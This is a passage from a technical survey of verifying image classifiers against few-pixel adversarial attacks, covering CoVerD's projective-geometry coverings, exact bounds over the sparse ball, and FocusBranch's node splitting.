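Gordon and colleagues describe the general construction. Instead of odd and even, it uses remainders after division by a prime number q, and it allows m + 1 digits instead of three. (This q has nothing to do with the query time q(k) in Calzone's recurrence.) For t = 4, the simplest choice is m = 4. A point is then a list of five digits from 0 to q − 1, not all zero, and lists that are multiples of each other count as one point. A block contains every point that solves one equation of the form

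a₀x₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ = 0 (modulo q).

These blocks cover every set of four points. Substituting a point into the equation gives one linear condition on the five coefficients. Four such conditions always have a solution in which the coefficients are not all zero, and this solution defines a block containing all four points. The same argument works for any t if m = t. If m is larger than t, a block contains the points that solve m − t + 1 equations at once.

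The blocks overlap very little, because four points usually satisfy only one equation in common and so lie in only one block. Four points in a common plane belong to at least q + 1 blocks, but with q = 23, only about one set in 529 is coplanar. A four-point set therefore lies in 1.045 blocks on average, compared with about four in Calzone's coverings for MNIST images.

### Why the sizes do not fit an image

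A projective geometry has

P = (qᵐ⁺¹ − 1)/(q − 1) points and s = (qᵗ − 1)/(q − 1) points per block,

so its size takes only certain values. None of them is 784 or 1,024, the numbers of pixels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The nearest miss for MNIST at t = 4 is q = 5 and m = 4, which gives 781 points and 781 blocks. Adding the three missing pixels to every block would complete the covering, but each block would then have 159 pixels, a fifth of the image, and GPUPoly would rarely prove it safe.

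Even an image of the right size may have no useful covering. For 364 pixels and t = 5, Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues find only one covering, with q = 3 and m = 5, and its blocks are too large to be useful, at 121 pixels each, or about a third of the image.

Gordon and colleagues had already adapted such coverings to other sizes. They start with a geometry that has too many points, keep v of them at random, and delete the rest from every block. Any t of the remaining points shared a block before the deletion, so they still share one. The deletion leaves blocks of different sizes, but a covering design requires equal ones, so they pad the short blocks with extra points and split the long ones into several blocks.

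CoVerD stops after the deletion because certification doesn't require blocks of equal size. Padding a short block would make it harder to prove. Splitting a long block in advance would add queries even when GPUPoly could prove the whole block, and if GPUPoly fails, the refinement loop splits the block anyway. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues call the resulting set of blocks a covering verification design.

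The Fano plane shows what happens to the blocks. Keeping the points 4, 5, 6 and 7 leaves

{}, {4,5}, {6,7}, {4,6}, {5,7}, {4,7}, {5,6},

while keeping 1, 2, 3 and 4 leaves

{1,2,3}, {1,4}, {1}, {2,4}, {2}, {3,4}, {3}.

Both lists cover all six pairs of the remaining points. At t = 2, the certifier can skip blocks with fewer than two points, so the first list requires six queries and the second requires four.

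### The mean and variance of the block sizes

The two lists look different, but in both the mean block size is 12/7 and the variance is 24/49. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues proved that this always happens. However one chooses the v points, the block sizes have

mean μ = vs/P,

variance σ² = μ × (1 + (v − 1)(s − 1)/(P − 1) − μ),

and the variance is never larger than the mean.

The proof uses the symmetry of the geometry, in which every point lies in the same number of blocks, r, and every pair of points lies in the same number of blocks, λ. If there are b blocks, the total number of times points appear in blocks is Pr when counted by point and bs when counted by block, so r = bs/P. After the deletion, v points remain, and each still lies in r blocks. The block sizes therefore add up to vr, and their mean is vr/b = vs/P.

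For the variance, one can count ordered pairs of different points in the same way. A block with z points contains z(z − 1) such pairs. In the full geometry, this count gives λ = b × s(s − 1)/(P(P − 1)). After the deletion there are v(v − 1) pairs, each in λ blocks, so the average of z(z − 1) over all blocks is

v(v − 1)s(s − 1)/(P(P − 1)) = μ(v − 1)(s − 1)/(P − 1).

Adding μ gives the average of z², and subtracting μ² gives the variance. (The published proof of this result uses induction on v.) Since (v − 1)/(P − 1) is at most v/P, the expression in brackets is at most 1, so the variance cannot exceed the mean.

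For an MNIST image with q = 23, m = 4 and t = 4, the numbers are

- P = (23⁵ − 1)/22 = 292,561 points, and the same number of blocks,
- s = (23⁴ − 1)/22 = 12,720 points per block,
- μ = 784 × 12,720/292,561 = 34.087,
- σ² = 34.087 × (1 + 783 × 12,719/292,560 − 34.087) = 32.518.

Each block of the geometry contains almost exactly one in 23 of the points, so after the deletion it contains about one in 23 of the pixels. The standard deviation of the block size is 5.7 pixels, and roughly two thirds of the blocks have between 29 and 39 pixels.

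### Fewer blocks than the Schönheim bound

According to the Schönheim bound, a covering of 784 pixels with blocks of 35 needs at least 305,917 blocks at t = 4. CoVerD's covering has 4% fewer blocks than this minimum, even though its mean block size is slightly smaller, at 34.087. This is possible because the bound applies only when no block has more than 35 pixels, and about 40% of CoVerD's blocks are larger than that.

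Unequal blocks can cover more sets because the number of four-pixel sets in a block rises steeply with its size. Two blocks of 35 pixels contain 104,720 four-pixel sets between them. A block of 45 and a block of 25 have the same total number of pixels but contain 161,645. But GPUPoly is more likely to fail on the larger block.

CoVerD's available coverings for MNIST images have, on average, 0.92 times as many blocks as the bound at t = 4 and 0.85 times as many at t = 5. Calzone's averaged 4.04 and 8.44 times the bound. At a similar block size, CoVerD therefore needs between a quarter and a fifth as many blocks as Calzone at t = 4, and about a tenth as many at t = 5.

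### Predicting the time without building the covering

CoVerD can choose among many geometries, each given by a pair of q and m. It considers those with enough points, a mean block size of at least t, and practically no blocks above 200 pixels. An MNIST image at t = 4 has 50 candidates, 41 of them with m = 4.

CoVerD still has a coarser choice of block sizes than Calzone, which could use almost any size up to 99. With m = 4, the primes 17, 19, 23 and 29 give mean sizes of about 46, 41, 34 and 27 pixels, with none in between. The construction also works for prime powers such as 25, which would give 31 pixels, but CoVerD excludes them because its software is too slow at multiplying matrices in the arithmetic they require.

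Building all 50 coverings to compare them would take too much time and memory, but CoVerD can predict a covering's running time from just the number of blocks of each size. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues observed that the block sizes closely follow a normal distribution with the mean and variance from the theorem. This is because the number of points in a block that survive a random deletion has a hypergeometric distribution, the distribution for drawing without replacement, which is close to normal at these sizes.

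If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the expected number of k-pixel blocks is

N(k) = b × [Φ((k + 0.5 − μ)/σ) − Φ((k − 0.5 − μ)/σ)].

For q = 23 and m = 4, this gives about 20,500 blocks of exactly 34 pixels, or 7% of the covering. The predicted running time for the whole covering is then

Σ N(k) × T(k), for k from t to 200,

where T(k) is the expected time for settling one k-pixel block, including refinements, as computed by Calzone's dynamic programme. CoVerD picks the candidate with the lowest total. The calculation takes a few seconds.

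Most of the planning time goes into sampling blocks to estimate success rates and query times. CoVerD samples sizes up to 200 pixels, twice as many as Calzone. Success rates are often zero for the largest blocks, so CoVerD reduces the sample from 400 blocks per size to 24 after ten sizes at which every sampled block has failed.

### Generating blocks one at a time

The chosen covering can also be too large to store before the deletion. One that CoVerD used at t = 5 comes from a geometry with 1,508,598 points, the same number of blocks, and 88,741 points in each block. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues calculate that it would take up 124 gigabytes at one byte per number. That is an underestimate, because numbers up to 1.5 million need three bytes each, which would triple the figure.

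CoVerD uses the equations directly, so it doesn't have to store the full blocks. It assigns a random point of the geometry to each pixel. To generate a block, it evaluates the block's equation at each pixel's point and keeps the pixels for which the result is zero. With q = 23 and m = 4, this takes 784 sums of five products per block, without evaluating the other 291,777 points of the geometry.

Each GPU has its own generator, a separate process that works through a fixed share of the equations. The GPU takes one block from the generator, processes it and all its refinements, and then takes the next. No process holds the whole covering, so memory no longer limits its size. Calzone stored its coverings and capped them at ten million blocks. At the average ratio of its covering sizes to the Schönheim bound, this cap ruled out blocks smaller than about 50 pixels at t = 5.

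CoVerD also needs no preparation for a new image size, because the generator works for any number of pixels. It still uses stored coverings for refinements, but these involve at most 200 pixels.

### One run in detail

Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues describe a complete run at t = 4 on an MNIST image and a fully connected network with 1,000 neurons. They compare two of the 50 candidates. The initial query times below follow from the other figures, assuming eight GPUs and the query time at the mean block size:

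| | q = 23, m = 4 | q = 19, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 292,561 | 137,561 |
| Mean block size | 34.087 | 41.263 |
| Success rate near the mean size | 94.05% | 65.85% |
| Query time near the mean size | 16.19 ms | 16.96 ms |
| Block size after the first refinement | 28 | 33 |
| Time for the initial queries | 9.9 min | 4.9 min |
| Predicted total time | 21.20 min | 27.92 min |

The covering with larger blocks would save five minutes on the initial queries, but far more of its blocks would fail, and refining them would take about 23 minutes instead of 11. CoVerD therefore selected the covering with smaller blocks, although it has more than twice as many.

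The run took 659,326 queries on eight A100 GPUs. At 16.19 milliseconds each, that gives

659,326 × 0.01619 s ÷ 8 ≈ 1,334 s,

or 22.2 minutes. The measured time was 23.49 minutes, so the queries account for about 95% of it. The rest may come from generating blocks and from GPUs that finished early and had to wait. Planning took another 63.5 seconds.

The run took 10.8% longer than predicted. Some underestimation is likely, because success rates from random blocks tend to be higher than those of the blocks created by refinement.

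Only 44% of the queries were for blocks of the first covering. The other 367,000 were refinements, and the unequal block sizes explain part of this number. If every block had 34 pixels, about 17,400 would fail. Covering 34 pixels with blocks of 28 takes at least five blocks, so refinement would start with about 87,000 queries. In the actual covering, about 38,000 blocks have 41 pixels or more. At a success rate of 65.85% or less, at least 13,000 of these alone should fail, and each needs several more queries.

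GPUPoly's bounds alone proved the image robust. The smallest block GPUPoly analyzed had eight pixels, so no four-pixel set reached the MILP solver.

### Speed compared with Calzone

Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues ran CoVerD and Calzone on Calzone's benchmarks, with the same networks, images and time limits. For images on which the network is robust, CoVerD was on average 1.3 times as fast as Calzone at t = 3, 2.8 times at t = 4 and 5.1 times at t = 5.

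These gains are smaller than the reduction in the number of blocks, which was about 4.4 times at t = 4 and 9.9 times at t = 5. A better first covering does not speed up refinement, which took more than half of the queries in the run above. Calzone could also reduce the effect of its poor coverings by starting with larger blocks. But the average at t = 5 may understate CoVerD's advantage, because Calzone often failed to finish within five hours.

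CoVerD saves the most time on the images that take longest. On the hardest benchmarks it was faster than Calzone for all but two images. The network was not robust on either, and CoVerD finished both within 140 seconds. At t = 4 it was slower on thirteen images, but both programs finished all of them within seven minutes. At t = 3 planning can take longer than the proof. For ConvSmallPGD, a small convolutional MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, CoVerD needed about 9,900 queries at t = 3, while Calzone's sampling alone takes nearly 39,000.

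Running times also vary by chance because CoVerD assigns points to pixels at random. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen later ran it three times on each of its hardest benchmarks. For one image, one run reached the five-hour limit and the other two finished.

### Six pixels, and the growth in queries

CoVerD was the first of these programs to be tried at t = 6. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues tested three networks at t = 5 and t = 6, with ten images each and a limit of five hours. CoVerD finished 73% of these problems and proved robustness at t = 6 within 42 minutes for some images.

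For ConvSmallPGD, the number of GPUPoly queries grew from 9,937 at t = 3 to 5,856,433 at t = 6, a factor of 589, or about 8.4 for each additional pixel. The number of pixel sets grew by a factor of four million over the same range. If a query takes 16 milliseconds, eight GPUs need 3.3 hours to run 5.9 million queries. If the number of queries grew by another factor of 8.4 at t = 7, they would take more than a day.

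The number of blocks would grow faster with t if their size were fixed. When m = t, a covering has roughly (v/μ)ᵗ blocks, so with 34-pixel blocks, raising t by one multiplies the number by about 23. But increasing the block size by 10% removes about 25% of the blocks at t = 3 and 44% at t = 6, while GPUPoly's success rate on a given block does not depend on t. The best block size therefore tends to rise with t. The figures for t = 6 fit this pattern. A complete proof with 5.9 million queries could use the covering for q = 13, which has 5.2 million blocks averaging 60 pixels, but not the one for q = 17, which has 25.6 million blocks.

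### What a better covering cannot fix

In the run at t = 4, CoVerD made 659,326 GPUPoly queries and no solver calls. The solver matters much more on networks where the bounds are loose. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues ran five solver processes alongside the eight GPUs for the networks that classify greyscale images, and 50 solver processes for the CIFAR-10 network.

As in Calzone, every t-pixel set on which GPUPoly fails needs the solver, but CoVerD's coverings may reduce repeated calls. A certifier that doesn't store earlier results can send such a set to the solver four times if the set lies in four blocks. In CoVerD's first covering, very few sets lie in more than one block.

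The success rate on large blocks also limits CoVerD, especially when time is short. Deng and colleagues tested it at t = 5 with 30 minutes per image on four H100 GPUs, leaving out images with a known attack. CoVerD proved 99 of 319 cases on convolutional networks, but only one of 421 on fully connected ones.

At 16 milliseconds per query, four GPUs can run roughly 450,000 queries within the half-hour limit. The covering for q = 17 has 1.5 million blocks and would take about 100 minutes even if every query succeeded. The covering for q = 13 has 402,234 blocks, few enough to fit within the limit, but they average 60 pixels. In the run above on the fully connected network, GPUPoly already failed on a third of the 41-pixel blocks.

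## Exact bounds over the sparse set, 2020 to 2025: tighter at a similar price

CoVerD runs fewer queries than Calzone, but each query still covers many images that no attacker could produce. At t = 4, a query on a 34-pixel block lets all 34 pixels change at once, although the attacker can change only four. Some blocks fail only because of these images. A certifier can exclude such images by changing only the concretisation step. It still computes a linear bound, but minimises it only over images in the box that differ from the original in at most t pixels.

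### Adding only the t largest contributions

As before, the backward pass ends with a linear lower bound on the margin, Σ wᵢxᵢ + c. Over a box, its minimum includes a contribution from each of the k free pixels,

dᵢ = min( wᵢ(aᵢ − x̄ᵢ), wᵢ(bᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ),

which is zero or negative. But if at most t pixels change, at least k − t of the k pixels contribute nothing, and the others cannot lower the bound by more than the t lowest contributions do together. An attacker can reach that total by moving those t pixels to their worst values, so for a block B

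minimum over the sparse set = Σ wᵢx̄ᵢ + c + the sum of the t lowest dᵢ in B.

Each pixel's effect on a linear function is independent of the others, so the certifier can find the worst set by picking the t pixels that lower the function most, without trying all C(k,t) combinations. For an upper bound, it picks the t pixels that raise the function most.

In the three-pixel example from the first section, the margin is x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ + 0.4, the original value is 1.4, and the contributions are −0.5, −1 and −0.5. At t = 1, a box query on pixels 1 and 2 fails because it lets both change, which gives −0.1. The new formula gives 1.4 − 1 = 0.4, both for these two pixels and for all three, so one query proves the network robust at t = 1. At t = 2 the formula gives −0.1, and the query correctly fails because a two-pixel attack exists.

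### Where the formula came from

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020), which is mainly about attacks confined to a small square, includes an early version of this method. The method bounds each neuron in the first layer by adding or subtracting its t largest absolute weights, then uses interval arithmetic for the remaining layers.

This version assumes that every pixel can move by a full unit in either direction. A grey pixel at 0.5 can only move by 0.5, and a black pixel cannot get any darker, so the bound is valid but not exact. In the three-pixel example at t = 1, this version subtracts 2 instead of 1 and gives −0.6.

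Interval arithmetic is usually too loose to prove much about an ordinary network, so Chiang and colleagues trained networks to have good bounds of this kind. They compared the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified with the results of Levine and Feizi's voting on random pixels:

| | t = 1 | t = 4 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained for interval bounds | 96.0% | 90.8% | 86.8% |
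| MNIST, voting | 90.3% | 79.1% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for interval bounds | 40.0% | 31.2% | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-10, voting | 68.6% | 61.3% | 45.0% |

On MNIST, the specially trained networks did better at every budget, and each certificate needs only one pass of interval arithmetic. On CIFAR-10, they classified fewer than half of the images correctly even without an attack, while voting classified 78.3% correctly.

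These results come from small fully connected networks. With a convolutional network, the MNIST figure at t = 4 fell to 75.9%, even though Chiang and colleagues enlarged the first layer's filters from 3 by 3 to 11 by 11 pixels to tighten the bounds. A likely reason is that interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately. It allows four changed pixels in every filter window at once, although only four pixels can change in the whole image.

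Linear bound propagation avoids much of this problem because it applies the formula to weights traced back through the whole network. *Examples*, in the documentation for Xu and colleagues' auto_LiRPA library, credits Chiang's group with the interval version and describes the library's backward version as the first in the literature.

Xu and colleagues also solved a similar problem for text, where an attacker may replace at most t words with synonyms. They used dynamic programming to find the lowest value of the linear bound after the first i words with j replacements, for every i and j. Since the words contribute independently, choosing the t replacements that lower the bound most would give the same answer.

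The image formulas still applied only to grey pixels with values between 0 and 1. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extended the exact formula to any range of values and to several colour channels in a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, first posted in November 2025. For a colour image, the certifier adds up each pixel's contributions across its channels, then selects the t lowest totals. Suppose one pixel contributes −0.2 in each of its three channels, and another contributes −0.5 in red and nothing in the other two. At t = 1, the certifier selects the first pixel because its total, −0.6, is lower. A program that selected single channel values would choose −0.5 and miss the stronger attack.

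### The convex hull of the sparse ball

A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Exact bounds over the sparse ball are therefore also exact over its hull. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen worked out the shape of this hull.

They measure how far each pixel has moved as a share of the distance available in that direction. If a pixel starts at 0.7 and can range from −1 to 1, moving it to 0.3 uses 0.4 of the 1.7 available below it, so its scaled distance is 0.235. An unchanged pixel has distance 0, and a pixel at either end of its range has distance 1 (unless it started there). Their theorem says that the convex hull contains exactly the images that

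- keep every pixel within its range, and
- have scaled distances that add up to at most t.

For colour images, each pixel's distance is the largest one among its channels.

Every image in the sparse ball meets both conditions, because at most t pixels have changed and none by more than 1. Each condition defines a convex set, so their intersection is convex and must contain the hull, which completes one half of the proof.

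It remains to show that the intersection contains nothing outside the hull. A closed and bounded convex set is the hull of its extreme points, the points that do not lie midway between two other points of the set. It is therefore enough to show that every extreme point of the intersection belongs to the sparse ball.

A grey image in the intersection is not an extreme point if one of its pixels has moved only part of the way, so that its distance lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the distances add up to less than t, we can move this pixel slightly in either direction and stay inside the set, and the image lies midway between the two results. If they add up to exactly t, a second pixel must also have moved part of the way, because t is a whole number. We can then increase one distance and reduce the other by the same small amount, or do the reverse, and the image again lies midway between the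 two results. Every distance in an extreme point must therefore be 0 or 1. At most t of them can be 1, so the image is in the sparse ball.

The MILP encoding has one binary variable qᵢ per pixel. If the solver lets each qᵢ take any value between 0 and 1, the encoding allows exactly the images in the hull, so no convex description of the ball can be tighter.

Linear bounds cannot exclude any part of the hull either. A successful query with the new formula proves that the network labels every image in the hull correctly, including, at t = 5, images with ten pixels changed halfway. If the network mislabels one of those, the query fails even if no five-pixel attack exists. A tighter linear relaxation cannot fix this, but splitting the block can, because the hulls of the smaller blocks leave out some of these images.

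### Similar volume, much worse bounds

Without the condition on the pixel ranges, the hull becomes a larger polytope, which Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen call ℓ1-like. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all changes. If every pixel starts in the middle of its range, the polytope is an ℓ1-ball stretched to fit the ranges. Replacing the sparse ball with this polytope might seem convenient because some existing certifiers handle ℓ1-balls.

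By volume, the polytope looks like an excellent approximation of the hull. For k pixels, the polytope has tᵏ/k! times the volume of the box. The part of it in which a given pixel leaves its range is a copy of the polytope scaled by (t − 1)/t, so it takes up (1 − 1/t)ᵏ of the polytope's volume. For a 34-pixel block at t = 4, that is 0.006% per pixel, or 0.19% for all 34. The polytope is therefore about 0.2% larger than the hull, while the box is about 10¹⁸ times as large as either.

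But a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner, and the polytope's corners are far outside the hull. An attacker limited only by the polytope could spend the whole budget on one pixel and move it t times as far as its range allows. The minimum is then

Σ wᵢx̄ᵢ + c + t × the lowest dᵢ.

These corners are long and thin, so they add almost no volume in high dimensions, but they can change the bound a lot.

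In the three-input example from the first section, with t = 2, the neuron n₁ = 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃ has a minimum of −12 over the box and −10.6 over the sparse ball. The formula finds the sparse minimum without checking each of the three pairs of inputs. It adds the two lowest of the contributions −1.4, −3 and −11.55 to the unperturbed value of n₁, 3.95, which gives 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. Over the polytope, the minimum is 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15. To reach it, the third input would have to fall from 0.65 to −2.65, below its lowest allowed value of −1.

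Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen continue the example with a second neuron, n₂ = −4y₁ + 2y₂ + 3y₃, and the output 2·ReLU(n₁) − ReLU(n₂) + 8, which they want to prove is never negative:

| Input set | Range of n₁ | Range of n₂ | Range of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | −12 to 12 | −9 to 9 | −1 to 32 |
| Sparse ball | −10.6 to 9.55 | −7 to 7.95 | 0.05 to 31.15 |
| Polytope | −19.15 to 9.95 | −7.25 to 8.75 | −0.75 to 34.60 |

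In each row, the lowest output comes from setting the first ReLU to 0 and the second to its maximum. Only the sparse ball keeps that maximum below 8, so only the exact formula proves the property.

### Selecting the contributions on a GPU

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen built the formula into GPUPoly, which uses it to compute every interval, both in the hidden layers and at the output. The number of steps grows linearly with the number of pixels, as it does for a box.

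To concretise over a box, GPUPoly divides the pixels among many threads, small tasks that the GPU runs in parallel, and each thread adds up the values for its own pixels. The threads then combine their totals in pairs until one number remains. In the new version, each thread also keeps a list of the t lowest contributions it has found. When two threads combine, they merge their lists and keep the t lowest entries. In the three-input example, one thread might hold −1.4 and −3 and another −11.55. The merged list is −11.55 and −3.

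Merging takes on the order of t operations per step instead of one, and the lists use some of the GPU's small shared memory. At full double precision, each thread would need t + 1 times as much shared memory as before. Storing the contributions in single precision reduces this from five times to three at t = 4.

This extra work is small compared with the rest of the query. Finding the four lowest of 34 contributions requires at most 136 comparisons, while propagating one neuron's bound back through a single layer requires 40,000 multiplications in a network with 200 neurons per layer.

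Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen found that mean query times for blocks of up to 200 pixels were similar to those of the original GPUPoly, and sometimes lower. Tighter intervals may explain the lower times, since they determine the signs of more neurons, which GPUPoly can then skip.

Since each query takes about as long as before, nearly every query saved is a net gain.

### One query for the whole image

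Unlike a box, the exact formula makes a single query on the whole image meaningful, so Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tried it at t = 1 on the first 100 test images for each of eight networks. Calzone had already established which of these images were robust. The table gives the results together with the speed-ups inside CoVerD, in a separate test with larger budgets:

| Network | Robust images at t = 1 | Proved with one query | t in the CoVerD test | Speed-up of CoVerD |
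|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 97 | 94 | 4 | 4.7 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 95 | 36 | 5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, ConvSmallPGD | 93 | 57 | 6 | 5.8 |
| MNIST, ConvMedPGD | 94 | 43 | 5 | 3.0 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 94 | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvSmallPGD | 75 | 0 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvMedPGD | 83 | 0 | 4 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmallPGD | 61 | 0 | 3 | 1.4 |

One query was enough to prove robustness for 94 of the 97 robust images on the fully connected network, but for no images on four of the eight networks.

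The formula is exact for a linear function, but the relaxations of the ReLUs remain loose, and they get looser as the block grows. Each neuron's interval has to cover the worst choice of pixels for that neuron, which can differ from one neuron to the next. At t = 1, a neuron is undecided if any one of the 784 pixels can change its sign. Checking the pixels separately would leave far fewer neurons undecided in each query.

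These failures hardly matter at t = 1, since 784 separate queries of 16 milliseconds take only 13 seconds on one GPU. For larger budgets, a certifier still has to divide the image into blocks because of them.

### How success depends on block size

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen measured the success rate for blocks of up to 200 pixels and budgets from one to six. They used three networks with one image each, and sampled 500 random blocks of each size.

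The exact formula's success rate was never lower than the box's and was often higher, especially for large blocks and small budgets, where the box adds the most contributions that an attacker cannot use. If all 34 pixels in a block contributed equally, the formula at t = 4 would add 12% of what the box adds. Real contributions are unequal, so the difference is smaller, and it disappears when a block has exactly t pixels.

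The polytope did much worse than the exact formula at every budget above one. At t = 5 and t = 6, it did worse than even the box, although the polytope has a far smaller volume.

Narrower intervals usually improve the final bound, but they can worsen it by changing the slope that CROWN and DeepPoly choose for a ReLU's lower line. In the three-input example, a box query on inputs 1 and 2 alone narrows n₁ to between −0.45 and 9.55. The slope switches from 0 to 1, so the lower line falls to −0.45 where the ReLU is 0. The backward pass then gives an output bound of −0.85, compared with 0.05 for the exact query on all three inputs. The measured success rates suggest that this rarely happens.

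### Larger blocks inside CoVerD

CoVerD can use the new bounds without any change to its coverings. Its planner estimates success rates by sampling, and because larger blocks now succeed more often, it tends to choose a covering with fewer and larger blocks.

For the main comparison, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen used the largest budget on which CoVerD had been tested for each network. They ran both versions three times per image, with eight A100 GPUs and a five-hour limit. For robust images, the new bounds made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast, depending on the network, with a geometric mean of 3.16. The table's speed-ups by network are based on the sums of their published times for individual images.

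Verifying the fully connected network on the first MNIST test image took 24 minutes with the old bounds and 3.4 minutes with the new ones. At 16 milliseconds per query, eight GPUs can run about 100,000 queries in 3.4 minutes. That is too few for the earlier covering, which has 292,561 blocks of about 34 pixels. A covering with q = 13 has only 30,941 blocks, averaging 60 pixels, and would leave plenty of time for refinement.

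The success rates also explain why CoVerD ran about three times as fast on the Fashion-MNIST networks, even though no single query had succeeded on a whole image. CoVerD's blocks have at most about 200 pixels, and the bounds can still succeed at these sizes.

The average speed-up leaves out seven images on which the old version reached the time limit in all three runs. The new version finished six of them every time, in 59 to 201 minutes. Including these images would probably have raised the average, since the old version needed more than 300 minutes for each.

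The gains were smallest on the largest MNIST network and on CIFAR-10. Deng and colleagues point out that verification in these cases relies heavily on the exact solver. The new formula does little to reduce solver calls because it gives the same result as the box on a set of exactly t pixels. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also used only five solver processes for every network, whereas the original CoVerD experiments used 50 for CIFAR-10. With fewer processes, the solver probably took a larger share of total time, which would make the speed-up look smaller.

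### When the new bounds are slower

The new version was sometimes slower, mostly on images for which an attack exists. On one such image for the fully connected network, the old version took 2.2 to 3.0 minutes to find an attack, and the new one took 2.2 to 20.7. The time depends partly on chance, because it depends on how soon the program reaches a set of t pixels that contains an attack. Larger blocks may also delay the search, because the program must refine them further before calling the solver. On another image for the same network, the old version took 4.6 to 58.4 minutes, and the new one took at most 13.5.

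When both versions finish within a minute or two, planning and other fixed overhead can take more time than the new version saves. The new version was consistently faster on the hardest images, which take hours.

The effect was even larger when Deng and colleagues ran tests at t = 5 with a half-hour limit. With the new bounds, CoVerD proved 42.5% of cases on fully connected networks, up from 0.2%, and 61.4% on convolutional ones, up from 31%. Half an hour is only enough time for coverings with large blocks, where the new bounds help most.

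## FocusBranch, 2026: choosing how much of the attack to fix

CoVerD can rule out a five-pixel attack only if one block contains all five changed pixels. An MNIST image needs roughly 7.8 million 35-pixel blocks to cover every such attack. A single query on the whole image leaves all five positions open and usually fails. FocusBranch, the certifier by Deng and colleagues, also allows intermediate queries, such as one that fixes the positions of two changed pixels and lets the other three be anywhere in the image.

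### A set of pixels and a level

FocusBranch divides the sparse ball into subproblems called nodes. Each node is defined by a set S of pixels and a level l from 0 to t, where S has at least l pixels. The node contains every image in the sparse ball that has at most t − l changed pixels outside S. If an image in the node has exactly t changed pixels, at least l of them are therefore in S.

Deng and colleagues give an example with eight pixels, t = 4, S = {1, 3, 7, 8} and l = 2. An attack on pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6 belongs to this node, because only two of them (5 and 6) lie outside S. An attack on pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7 does not, because three of them (2, 4 and 5) lie outside S.

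At level 0, all t changes may lie outside S, so the node is the entire sparse ball and one query covers the whole image. At level t, all changes must lie inside S, so S is an ordinary block. CoVerD solves this level-t subproblem when it uses the exact bounds of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen.

At the levels in between, a node covers many pixel sets with few free pixels in S. Suppose t = 5, l = 2 and S is a single pair of pixels. The node covers all 79 million five-pixel sets that contain this pair. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, so one successful query for each pair would complete the proof.

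Larger sets reduce the number of nodes further. At level 3, every three-pixel set must lie inside some S, so for any five changed pixels, some S contains at least three and leaves at most two outside. With 35 pixels in each S, the minimum number of nodes is 12,388, compared with 7.8 million at level 5.

As with a query on the whole image, the disadvantage is looser relaxations. Here they are looser because t − l pixels can be anywhere. Raising the level leaves fewer such pixels and usually tightens the bounds, but covering the ball then takes more nodes.

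### The lowest value over a node

FocusBranch uses linear bound propagation and changes only the concretisation step. As before, let dᵢ be the most that pixel i can lower the linear function, written as a negative number or zero. The minimum over a node is

Σ wᵢx̄ᵢ + c + the sum of the l lowest dᵢ in S + the sum of the t − l lowest dᵢ among all remaining pixels.

The remaining pixels include those in S that the first sum did not use.

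In the eight-pixel example, suppose that pixels 1 to 8 can lower the function by 0.5, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, respectively. These amounts are invented, but they lead to the same choices as in the paper. The two strongest pixels in S are 1 and 7, which together lower the function by 0.9. The two strongest of the other six are 2 and 4, which together lower it by 1.7, for a total of 2.6.

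Over the whole ball, the four strongest pixels are 2, 4, 5 and 6, with a total of 3.0. But all four lie outside S, where the node allows only two. If the function is 2.8 at the original image, its minimum is 0.2 over the node and −0.2 over the whole ball, so only the query on the node succeeds.

The formula is exact for a linear function, which one can show by improving any given choice of pixels step by step:

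1. Changing another pixel never raises the minimum, so the attacker can use the whole budget. If some pixel in S is still unchanged, adding it does not affect the limit outside S. If all of S has changed, it accounts for at least l changes, so there is still room outside.
2. With t changed pixels, the node's condition is that at least l of them lie in S. If one of the l strongest pixels in S is missing from the choice, the choice must contain a weaker pixel from S. Swapping the two cannot raise the function.
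3. Once the choice contains the l strongest pixels in S, it meets the condition. The other t − l pixels can be any others, so the strongest ones are best.

FocusBranch uses the formula for every hidden neuron's interval as well as for the margins.

### Two ways to split a node

When a query fails, FocusBranch replaces the node with smaller ones, called its children. If S has more than l pixels, it splits S with a covering design, as Calzone does. The new blocks only have to cover the l-pixel subsets of S, though, instead of the t-pixel subsets. For S = {1, 3, 7, 8} and l = 2, three blocks are enough:

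{1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8}, {3, 7, 8}.

Each of the six pairs in S lies in at least one of them. The children keep level 2.

If S has exactly l pixels, FocusBranch can no longer remove one, so it adds one and raises the level by one. In an eight-pixel image, the node {1, 3} at level 2 has six children at level 3, one for each remaining pixel. In an MNIST image, the same node has 782 children.

If S has t pixels and the level is t, FocusBranch cannot split the node further. The node is then a box with t free pixels, and FocusBranch passes it to the MILP solver.

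With either kind of split, every image in the node belongs to at least one child. When FocusBranch splits using a covering, if at least l of the image's changed pixels lie in S, some block contains l of them, so at most t − l remain outside that block. If fewer than l lie in S, one block contains them all, and the number outside stays the same. When FocusBranch adds a pixel, if the image has changed pixels outside S, the child that adds one of them has one fewer change outside, as its higher level requires. If there are no changes outside S, the image belongs to every child.

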